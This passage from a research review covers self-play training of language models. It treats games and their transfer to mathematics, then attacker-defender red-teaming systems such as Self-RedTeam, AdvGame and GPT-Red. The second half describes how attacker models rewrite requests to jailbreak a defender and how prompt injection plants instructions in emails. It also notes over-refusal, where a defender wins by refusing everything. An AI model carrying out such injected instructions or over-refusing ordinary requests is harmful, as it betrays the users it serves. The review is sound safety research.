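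When Liu and colleagues trained a model without the baseline, it stopped writing out its reasoning. Somewhere between 100 and 200 training steps, its responses shrank from about 2,000 characters to little more than a move such as "bet". Its mathematics score fell from 35% to 12%, and its general reasoning score from 44% to 40%. With separate baselines, responses stayed at 1,300 to 1,500 characters and the general reasoning score rose from 40% to 47%.

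Liu and colleagues attribute the collapse to noisy gradients, which spiked erratically without the baseline and then fell to almost zero. But in the tic-tac-toe example, separate baselines reduce the average squared advantage only from 0.9 to 0.81, so unequal seats alone don't obviously explain its severity. The games' simplicity may have contributed, since a model can play Kuhn poker passably without writing out any reasoning.

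The collapse is not inevitable either. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MARSHAL*, used a similar method on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a small version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Their model had already learned to reason before this training. Removing the separate averages lowered most scores of the models trained on the two competitive games, but they report no collapse. It made little difference to the model trained on Hanabi, where both players have similar returns. (Models that set their own tasks can collapse for another reason. According to *Survive or Collapse* (2026), they do so irreversibly once nothing filters the tasks they train on.)

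### Self-play or a fixed opponent

Liu and colleagues also trained models against fixed opponents. Training collapsed when the opponent moved at random. Models trained against the language models Mistral-Small-3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite improved at first and then levelled off, and they gained less on reasoning benchmarks than models trained through self-play.

The model trained against Gemini won none of its games against Gemini at step 16, 37.5% at step 128 and 62.5% at step 384. In self-play, the model won 50.9–52.3% of games against its own version from 16 steps earlier. Liu and colleagues take the rising win rate against Gemini as a sign of exploitation and the steady rate in self-play as a sign of continued learning. But ordinary improvement would also raise the win rate against Gemini, and a learner that has stalled or is cycling would also win about half its games against a recent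 copy, so the benchmark scores are better evidence for self-play than these win rates.

Yuan and colleagues found a clearer case of overfitting. When moving first at tic-tac-toe, a model trained on that game against a fixed expert program scored 88, while one trained on it through self-play scored 75. At Connect Four, which neither model had practised, the expert-trained model scored 20 and the self-play model scored 31. A model trained only on Kuhn poker against a fixed expert scored exactly zero in all five other games. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to a collapse of its strategy, but the zeros could also mean that it no longer produced legal moves.

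### GameSmith: games written by a language model

Models soon have little left to learn from SPIRAL's three games. Tic-tac-toe, for example, is a draw with best play, so two perfect players would always receive zero and have nothing more to learn. *GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in four models trained on the three games. Draws rose from 7–13% of games early in training to 25–31% at the end.

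To solve this problem, they had GPT-5 write new games. It first describes the rules, then programs them inside one of three templates based on SPIRAL's games. GPT-5 cannot change the template's own code, which hides private information and assigns the rewards, so every game is zero-sum. In one new card game, the hand whose total is closest to a target without exceeding it wins. In one of the board games, players capture an opposing stone by placing their own stones on both sides of it.

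An automatic test then replays each game from the same random seeds under slightly different conditions. Replacing the opponent's hidden cards, for example, must not change anything that the player sees before the cards are revealed. When two simple bots play to maximise their own scores, at least a quarter of the games must have a winner. A different language model, Qwen3-32B, also writes code for the game from the same description, and both versions must produce the same results in 60 replayed games. GPT-5 proposed 80 games, and 26 entered the collection. These 26 and the three original games, with changes to rules, size and notation, made 336 variants.

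Li and colleagues planted 30 bugs in the original games, and the tests caught them all. When a bug swapped the winner and the loser, only the comparison with the second program revealed it. The rewards still summed to zero, so the simplest check, whether they sum to zero, would have missed it.

SPIRAL's running averages work badly with hundreds of variants, because each variant comes up only a few times. GameSmith therefore uses a new baseline called CRAB and plays each selected variant five times per training step. For each of the five games, CRAB takes the average result y of the other four from the same seat. It combines y with a prediction m, which a linear model makes from the rules, the size and the seat, using results from earlier steps:

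b = (4y + 4m)/8.

If the other four games were three wins and a loss, y is 0.5. With m = 0.1, the baseline is 0.3. CRAB also takes into account V, a rough estimate of how good the current position is, on a scale from −1 to 1:

A = R − b − 0.5V.

A win then has an advantage of 0.3 from a strong position (V = 0.8) and 1.1 from a weak one (V = −0.8). In a test on a frozen model, the combined baseline had a mean squared error of 0.096, compared with 0.240 for the other four games alone and 0.129 for the prediction alone.

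### Separating distillation from self-play

GameSmith trains a model in two stages. In the first, called distillation, a much larger model, Qwen3-32B, plays the games against itself and writes out its reasoning. The smaller model learns to imitate this output and receives no reward for winning. In the second stage, the smaller model plays against itself and learns from the results with CRAB. The table gives average scores on 13 benchmarks of mathematics, knowledge, logic and spatial reasoning. The three middle columns all show distillation from the same teacher with the same amount of text.

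| Model | Untrained | Distilled from non-game problems | Distilled from SPIRAL's games | Distilled from GameSmith's games | After self-play on GameSmith's games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.8 | 60.6 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 67.2 | 68.4 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1 | 53.7 | 42.7 | 47.9 | 48.8 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 61.8 | 62.7 | 65.1 | 65.4 |

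For the smallest model, distillation added 17.0 points and self-play added 2.4. Across all four models, self-play added between 0.3 and 2.8 points. The self-play figures may be slightly too high, because Li and colleagues apparently report the best of seven checkpoints for self-play but always the final one for distillation. When SPIRAL's baseline replaced CRAB, self-play raised the smallest model's score by only 0.2 points, and the score was below its starting level for most of training.

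Most of the gain from distillation is not specific to games. Training on the same teacher's reasoning about ordinary logic and mathematics problems raised the smallest model's score by 15.3 points, 1.7 fewer than training on the teacher's play of GameSmith's games. The game data did about 3 points better on two other models and 5.8 points worse on Mistral-Nemo. But the game data did not require problems with known answers, which Li and colleagues needed for the non-game data because they kept only correct solutions.

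The teacher's written reasoning was essential. When Li and colleagues kept only the moves, the smallest model's score fell to 28.8, far below its score before training. Distilling from more types of game also helped, raising the score from 59.1 with 4 types to 63.5 with 23 for the same number of recorded games. With all 29 types, the score hardly improved after the first 1,000 recordings.

### Stratagem: rewarding the style of reasoning

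A win earns the same reward whether the model worked through the possible cases or relied on a rule of thumb such as "a king beats a queen". Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, tried to favour reasoning that might be useful outside the game. They had GPT-4 grade the model's reasoning and changed SPIRAL's advantage to

A′ = φA + 0.2ψ.

φ, from 0 to 1, measures how abstract and well structured the reasoning is. ψ, from −1 to 1, measures whether the reasoning deepens and adapts from turn to turn. Both players can earn a high ψ in the same game, so the training signal is only partly mirrored. The signal also depends on another model's evaluation, so it loses some of the appeal of having rules determine the winner.

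Multiplying by φ scales losses as well as wins. As intended, a win by abstract reasoning (φ = 1) counts in full and a win by a rule of thumb (φ = 0) counts for nothing. But a loss by abstract reasoning also receives the full penalty, while a loss by a rule of thumb receives none. Since advantages average roughly zero for each seat, φ mainly determines which games count in training, and only ψ directly rewards a style of reasoning.

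Stratagem raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 10% to 20%, and on the 2023 AMC, an easier one, from 50% to 60%. These sets contain 30 and 40 problems, so the gains are three and four more correct answers. Feng and colleagues' own run of SPIRAL reached only 45% on the AMC problems, below Qwen3-4B-Base, although Liu and colleagues had reported 61.6%. Feng and colleagues used about 30 GPU-hours per run, compared with about 200 for the original SPIRAL run, which may explain some of the difference.

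### Does skill at games carry over to mathematics?

The main evidence for transfer comes from SPIRAL, in which Liu and colleagues compared self-play with imitation of 25,000 winning games played by Qwen3-32B. The table shows average scores on eight benchmarks, six of them mathematical. The training data contained no benchmark problems.

| Model | Untrained | After imitating expert games | After self-play |
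|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| OctoThinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Self-play improved all five models and outperformed imitation on each. The three base models, which had not yet learned to follow instructions, gained 8 to 10.5 points, while the other two gained only 1.4 to 2 points.

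Base models may gain more because they have more to learn about producing a usable answer. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base won 17.5% of its tic-tac-toe games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, while a player choosing moves at random won 24.5%. In a dice game, the base model won 0.2% and the version trained to follow instructions won 97.6%. Poor strategy alone could hardly produce such a low win rate at dice, so the base model probably gave many invalid replies. If it also failed to finish or present its answers to mathematics problems, almost any training that made it reason in an orderly way would raise its score. In that case, training on games would bring out ability the model already had.

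Yuan and colleagues found something similar in an outside test. They applied SPIRAL to Qwen3-4B, which had already learned to reason, and its average on seven benchmarks rose from 60.74 to 63.75. The whole gain came from the AMC, where the score rose by 10 points, or four problems, and AQUA, a set of multiple-choice problems, where it rose from 39.8% to 51.2%. But before SPIRAL training, the model scored over 80% on AQUA when several copies worked together, so its low score when working alone may partly reflect how it presented its answers. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, the score fell by two points after SPIRAL and by 4.5 after the researchers' own method.

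Differences in how studies test a model can change its score by as much as the reported gains. For untrained Qwen3-4B-Base on the 2023 AMC problems, Feng and colleagues report 50%, Liu and colleagues report 42.4%, and Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026) report 29.7% in *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*. This 20.3-point range is slightly larger than SPIRAL's gain of 19.2 points on the same problems. Comparisons within one study are therefore much more reliable than comparisons between studies.

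Molfetta and colleagues also provide the clearest evidence that transfer can fail. They trained separate programs to play four board games by self-play and search, then used written explanations of the searches to guide language models. The language models did not play against themselves, so this is not a direct test of SPIRAL. Qwen3-4B-Base improved from 24.1 to 36.6 on six mathematics benchmarks, but moves from a simple rule-based bot raised it to 33.9, so most of the gain did not require expert play. Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode on, won 62.7% of games it had not trained on, up from 53.7%, while its mathematics score barely moved, from 74.9 to 75.0. Llama-3.1-8B also played unfamiliar games better, but its mathematics score slipped from 19.5 to 19.2.

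Liu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 classify 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions to look for reasoning patterns that might carry over from games to mathematics. Late in training, the model being trained worked case by case in 72% of games and 71% of solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions. These figures are consistent with transfer, but they don't show that the games caused the change in the solutions, because other training could also encourage a model to work through cases.

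It is also unclear how much the opposing rewards matter. In SPIRAL, training on Kuhn poker alone raised Qwen3-4B-Base to 43.4, almost as high as training on all three games together. But in experiments by Yuan and colleagues, a model trained only on cooperative Hanabi averaged 62.05 on the seven benchmarks, slightly above the 61.38 for a model trained only on Kuhn poker. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) reports that training only on puzzles, with no opponent, raised the best results that OLMo3-7B, a non-Qwen model, could reach on hard mathematics over repeated attempts.

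## Attacker and defender language models: opposite rewards or different ones

The rules of tic-tac-toe and poker determine who wins. Developers who train language models to refuse harmful requests have no such rules, so they use another model as the judge. They disagree about whether an attacker's reward should be the exact negative of the defender's.

A jailbreak is a rewording that gets a model to comply with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. Red teaming means deliberately looking for such failures. A model trained on a fixed collection of jailbreaks may learn to resist only those, so several groups now train an attacker, which rewrites requests, together with the defender that answers them. *ReSI* (2026) distinguishes methods that train two models from methods that use one model for both roles. Of two papers at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Self-RedTeam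 uses one model with mirrored rewards, while AdvGame uses two models with rewards that do not sum to zero.

### Self-RedTeam: one model, mirrored rewards

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both attacker and defender. In each round, the model rewrites a harmful or benign request as the attacker, then answers the rewritten request as the defender, without seeing the attacker's reasoning. A judge model, WildGuard, labels whether the rewritten request is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. The training includes benign requests because a defender that saw only harmful ones could win by refusing everything.

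The mirrored reward has two terms. The defender gains the harm term if its response is harmless and loses it otherwise. It gains the refusal term for refusing a harmful request or answering a benign one, and loses it for doing the opposite. The attacker receives the negative of both. If each term is worth 1 point, the possible results are:

| Rewritten request | Defender's response | Harm term | Refusal term | Defender's total | Attacker's total |
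|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | 1 | 1 | 2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Harmless reply that isn't a refusal | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −1 | −1 | −2 | 2 |
| Benign | Harmless answer | 1 | 1 | 2 | −2 |
| Benign | Refusal | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Benign | Harmful answer | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The full reward is only partly mirrored because it has two further terms. The first applies to both roles, which gain points for keeping their private reasoning separate from their public text and lose points for failing to. The second applies only to the attacker, which gains points if the judge puts the rewritten request in the same class as the original, harmful or benign, and loses points if not.

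*CHASE* (2026), which trains a separate attacker and defender, warns against adding success and faithfulness in this way because an attacker can trade one for the other. If the faithfulness term is also worth 1 point, an attacker that turns a benign request into a harmful one and gets a harmful answer earns 2 − 1 = 1, while a faithful rewrite that fails earns −2 + 1 = −1.

If one network played both roles and maximised the sum of their rewards, the mirrored terms would cancel and give it no signal for learning to attack or defend. Liu and colleagues therefore credit the text written in each role only with that role's reward. They also normalise the advantages separately for each role, which they found critical for learning from opposite rewards. SPIRAL similarly keeps separate baselines for the two players in a game.

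### What the safety theorem assumes

Liu and colleagues prove that if the two roles reach a Nash equilibrium, the defender responds safely to every possible prompt. They prove this for a simplified reward of −1 for an unsafe response and between 0 and 1 for a safe one, which the defender maximises and the attacker minimises.

The proof is by contradiction. If some prompt still got an unsafe response at equilibrium, an attacker that always sent that prompt would reduce the defender's reward to −1. The equilibrium attacker does at least as well, so it must also reduce the defender's reward to −1. But a defender that refused everything would get at least 0, so the defender could gain by changing its policy, which contradicts the definition of an equilibrium.

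In this argument, "safe" means only that the judge rates the response as safe, so a harmful response that the judge wrongly rates as safe can still occur at equilibrium. The argument also requires that the judge never give a refusal a negative score, even when the request is benign. The reward used in training meets this condition only if the harm term is at least as large as the refusal term, and the proof carries over only if the harm term is larger. If the terms are equal, as the table shows, a harmful answer to a request that the judge rates as benign scores 0, the same as a refusal.

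The theorem does not cover the reward terms for format and faithfulness either. Liu and colleagues treat format and faithfulness as constraints on the policies each side may use, and the reward terms as soft penalties for breaking those constraints. Their guarantee then holds exactly only in the limit of infinitely large penalties. The proof also relies on a defender that refuses everything, which is excluded because one of the constraints forbids refusing benign requests. The proof could instead use a defender that refuses harmful requests and answers benign ones safely, but this defender would have to tell the two apart, which the attacker tries to prevent.

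*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that the guarantee holds only on average. Suppose a defender answers a certain prompt perfectly nine times in ten, scoring 1, and unsafely once, scoring −1, for an average of 0.8. If the defender averages only 0.5 on other prompts available to the attacker, the attacker gains nothing by sending this one, and the occasional unsafe answer can persist at equilibrium.

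Wen and colleagues use a stricter notion, subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the defender must respond optimally to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. As long as a refusal or another safe reply with a score of at least 0 is always available, every response the defender gives is then safe. This theorem does not require the rewards to sum to zero, and its proof does not need the attacker's reward at all. In practice, though, a defender can only learn to handle prompts that something makes it face, and an attacker that looks for its worst prompts is one way to provide them. (In training, Wen and colleagues do use a mirrored reward, plus a format term for the attacker.)

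Neither theorem shows that training will reach an equilibrium. In Self-RedTeam's training games, the defender's rate of harmless responses levelled off near 100%, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that the defender was close to the safe region. But one of their trained models, based on Qwen2.5-7B, still gave harmful responses to 49% of the jailbreak prompts in WildJailbreak, a standard collection. At the equilibrium the theorem describes, no prompt would reliably get a harmful response.

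### Self-play against training one side

Liu and colleagues compared self-play with training only one role. When they trained an attacker against a fixed defender, a single type of attack came to make up 86.3% of its output. In self-play, no type exceeded 30%. As the defender improves, each successful attack stops working, so the attacker has to keep finding others.

The defender-only version trained on fixed requests. The next table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B. The first two columns give the share of jailbreak prompts that got a harmful response, so lower is better. HarmBench is another standard collection of harmful requests. The last column measures general helpfulness as the share of answers that a judge preferred to GPT-4o's. "Imitation" means the model also trained on ordinary good answers to preserve its ability to converse.

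| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | Benign requests answered | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.8% | 86.4% | 99.2% | 33.4% |
| Defender only | 13.2% | 59.4% | 98.5% | 22.9% |
| Self-play | 7.6% | 31.8% | 94.0% | 20.7% |
| Defender only, with imitation | 15.9% | 56.6% | 99.2% | 35.6% |
| Self-play, with imitation | 16.1% | 48.9% | 97.9% | 34.9% |

Without imitation, self-play made the model much safer than defender-only training did, but both methods reduced its helpfulness score by about a third. Imitation restored helpfulness but removed much of self-play's safety advantage. With imitation, the two methods were equally safe on HarmBench, though self-play remained better on WildJailbreak. For the larger Qwen2.5-14B, self-play with imitation was better on both benchmarks, scoring 6.4% against 8.4% on HarmBench and 37.2% against 50.5% on WildJailbreak (lower is better).

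Some of the self-play model's advantage may come from extra data, because the attacker's rewrites increased the number of training examples by 50%. The defender-only model quickly reached almost perfect scores on its fixed training requests but did worse than the self-play model on most unfamiliar ones, as an agent trained against a single scripted opponent might.

### AdvGame: swapped goals

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* that an attacker should not receive the negative of the defender's reward. Their judge rewards the defender for complying with benign requests and for deflecting harmful ones by engaging with the user and offering safe, related information. Gibberish does neither, so an attacker with the negated reward could succeed by making the defender produce it. They consider this too easy, and expect such training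 to miss the equilibrium and leave the defender vulnerable to real attacks. Similarly, a task-setter can win by setting impossible tasks.

They swap the goals instead. On a harmful request, the defender's goal is deflection and the attacker's is to make it comply. On a benign request, the defender's goal is to comply and the attacker's is to make it deflect. The attacker thus has to make the defender mistake one kind of request for the other. The following scores for a harmful request are invented to show the difference:

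| Defender's output | Deflection score | Compliance score | Defender's reward | Attacker's reward, negated | Attacker's reward, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, useful redirection | 9 | 0 | 9 | −9 | 0 |
| Harmful answer | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the negated reward, the attacker earns as much from gibberish as from a harmful answer, whereas with swapped goals it earns nothing from gibberish. In the first two rows, the swapped rewards add up to 9, so the two sides are still strictly opposed and the two designs are equivalent for these outputs. The designs differ only when the defender neither deflects well nor complies, so the swap matters only if attackers can often cause such outputs.

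The objection also applies less clearly to Self-RedTeam than to a negated version of AdvGame's reward. WildGuard would presumably label gibberish as harmless and not a refusal. A gibberish reply to a benign request would then give the defender its full 2 points and the attacker −2. A gibberish reply to a harmful request would give both sides 0, which is better for the attacker than a refusal but worse than a harmful answer.

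Paulus and colleagues also use separate models for the attacker and defender. They argue that a model that can be prompted to write harmful attacks is necessarily unsafe as a defender, and that sharing parameters mixes up the two goals. Wen and colleagues likewise criticise Self-RedTeam for forcing opposing updates on the same parameters. Developers can also use a separate attacker to test other models.

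### What the ablations show about the swap

AdvGame differs from Self-RedTeam in two more ways. First, its judge compares two outputs and picks the better one instead of scoring each separately, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) then makes the preferred output more likely relative to the other. Second, AdvGame generates training examples using a moving average of each model's weights instead of the latest weights, and the averaged models are the final product.

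The table shows Paulus and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-7B. The percentages are again the share of jailbreak prompts that succeeded. For the last three rows, the researchers changed one part of AdvGame at a time.

| Model | HarmBench | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.6% | 69.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% |
| AdvGame with GRPO | 14.9% | 22.3% |
| AdvGame with DPO | 4.7% | 8.5% |
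| AdvGame with DPO, fixed attacker | 5.1% | 16.6% |
| AdvGame with DPO, outputs scored one at a time | 14.1% | 30.8% |
| AdvGame with DPO, no averaged weights | 19.9% | 49.5% |

AdvGame's version with GRPO, which SWE-growth also used, is the closest to Self-RedTeam. It keeps the swapped goals and separate models, but its judge scores single outputs. On HarmBench it did only 1.9 points better than Self-RedTeam, compared with 12.1 points for the full method. Much of AdvGame's gain on HarmBench may therefore come from pairwise judging and averaged weights. The last row supports this, because AdvGame without averaged weights did worse than Self-RedTeam on both collections, even with swapped goals, separate models and a pairwise judge.

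On WildJailbreak, the GRPO version's lead over Self-RedTeam was much larger, at 18.8 points. The swapped goals may have contributed, but so may the separate models, a different judge or more training. Paulus and colleagues allowed up to 48 hours on 16 GPUs per run, while Liu and colleagues' runs took two to four hours on four GPUs. The GRPO version also answered fewer of the benign requests in WildJailbreak, 93.6% compared with 98.4% for Self-RedTeam.

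Paulus and colleagues never train the same system with the attacker's reward negated instead of swapped, so their argument about gibberish is plausible but not directly tested. The appendix tests other design choices, namely the attacker's written reasoning, a smaller judge, and whether the attacker trains against the defender's better responses. It also tests pairwise judging and averaged weights with GRPO, where averaging made the defender much less safe, raising the attack success rate on HarmBench from 14.9% to 33.6%.

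The fixed-attacker row shows the value of training against an opponent that learns. The fixed attacker learned to write in the required format but not to jailbreak better. The success rate hardly changed on HarmBench but nearly doubled on WildJailbreak. Fixing the attacker is a milder change than Liu and colleagues' defender-only training, which removed the attacker, because a fixed attacker still rewrites requests.

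AdvGame's advantage over Self-RedTeam also depends on the attack. Paulus and colleagues ran three programs that adapt their attacks to the model under test. The two that write readable prompts succeeded 7.2% and 10.0% of the time against AdvGame, and 37.2% and 40.3% against Self-RedTeam. The third, which produces unreadable text, succeeded slightly more often against AdvGame (25.3%) than against Self-RedTeam (23.4%). Paulus and colleagues designed AdvGame for readable attacks.

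With Llama-3.1-8B, the gains in safety came with a larger drop in helpfulness. AdvGame with DPO reduced the attack success rate on HarmBench from 25.0% to 7.4%, but it also reduced the share of WildJailbreak's benign requests that the model answered from 98.8% to 69.9%. The GRPO version was the safest, with an attack success rate of 1.7%, but answered only 45.6% of the benign requests. Paulus and colleagues attribute the drop to a weak attacker that rarely produced difficult benign requests, so the defender had little practice in recognising them. Llama trained with Self-RedTeam also answered fewer benign requests, at 72.8%.

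### Later systems with mirrored rewards

Several other systems from 2026 kept their main rewards mirrored. In *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), one model plays both roles, and the attacker's reward is 1 minus the defender's. Wang and colleagues say this stabilises training because the two roles cannot both improve their scores. Paulus and colleagues' swap deliberately allows a little joint improvement, since both roles score better when they avoid gibberish. After training, six attack methods succeeded against Wang and colleagues' Qwen2.5-7B in 1.3–3.0% of attempts, down from 38.6–94.5%. But their reward covers only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would get the highest possible defence score.

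Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) respond more directly to AdvGame in *Learning to Attack and Defend*. They train separate models with GRPO, which Paulus and colleagues had found unstable. A judge scores how fully a response achieves the attacker's harmful goal, from 0 to 1. The attacker earns this score, A, and the defender earns 1 − A. The attacker also earns points for the quality of its prompts, and the defender for helpful answers to benign requests, which the attacker does not rewrite.

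This design avoids the gibberish problem while keeping the rewards mirrored. Gibberish achieves no harmful goal, so A is 0 and the defender gets the full point. The problem that Paulus and colleagues describe arises when the judge scores the quality of the defence, because gibberish then helps the attacker. When the judge scores the success of the attack instead, gibberish helps the defender, which may then learn to produce it. Bullwinkel and colleagues guard against one form of this by giving the defender no reward if it answers an English request largely in a non-Latin script.

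Attacks on their defender, also based on Qwen2.5-7B, succeeded 8.1% of the time on HarmBench after it was trained against a 7-billion-parameter attacker and 4.7% after training against a 14-billion-parameter one. The second figure equals AdvGame's, but the two aren't directly comparable, because Bullwinkel and colleagues measured 18.8% for the original model, where Paulus and colleagues measured 31.6%, and they took AdvGame's results from its paper instead of testing it themselves. On WildJailbreak, attacks on their two defenders succeeded 31.7% and 21.2% of the time, much more often than the 8.5% reported for AdvGame. Still, the HarmBench results suggest that safety can improve greatly even with a mirrored core.

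Training was stable in every variant Bullwinkel and colleagues tried, but the defender ended up less safe on average when the attacker started untrained. Resisting weak attacks is easier than inventing new ones, so the defender got ahead and almost every attack failed, which left the defender little to learn from. In their full method, they therefore train the attacker alone first. Their attackers still came to rely on a few kinds of attack, which may explain why the defenders did less well on unfamiliar ones.

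OpenAI chooses the reward according to the task. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained with about as much computation as the reinforcement learning stage of its recent GPT-5 models. When the attacker tries to get a forbidden answer, the rewards are opposed, with the attacker maximising a harmfulness score that the defender minimises. Most of the training environments involve prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in something the defender reads, such as an email. The rewards there are usually asymmetric. The attacker is rewarded if its planted instruction is carried out, and the defender is rewarded if it ignores the instruction and finishes the user's task. If the defender ignores the instruction but fails at the task, neither side is rewarded. A strictly mirrored reward would reward the attacker for that failure,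 as in the gibberish example.

Wallace and colleagues compared opponents but not the two kinds of reward. In smaller experiments, defenders became more robust when the attacker also learned than when it stayed fixed. An attacker that trained alone mainly learned to beat its training opponent and did worse against others. Even in self-play, attackers that faced a single defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-Red against a varied group of defenders, so it had to look for each one's particular weaknesses.
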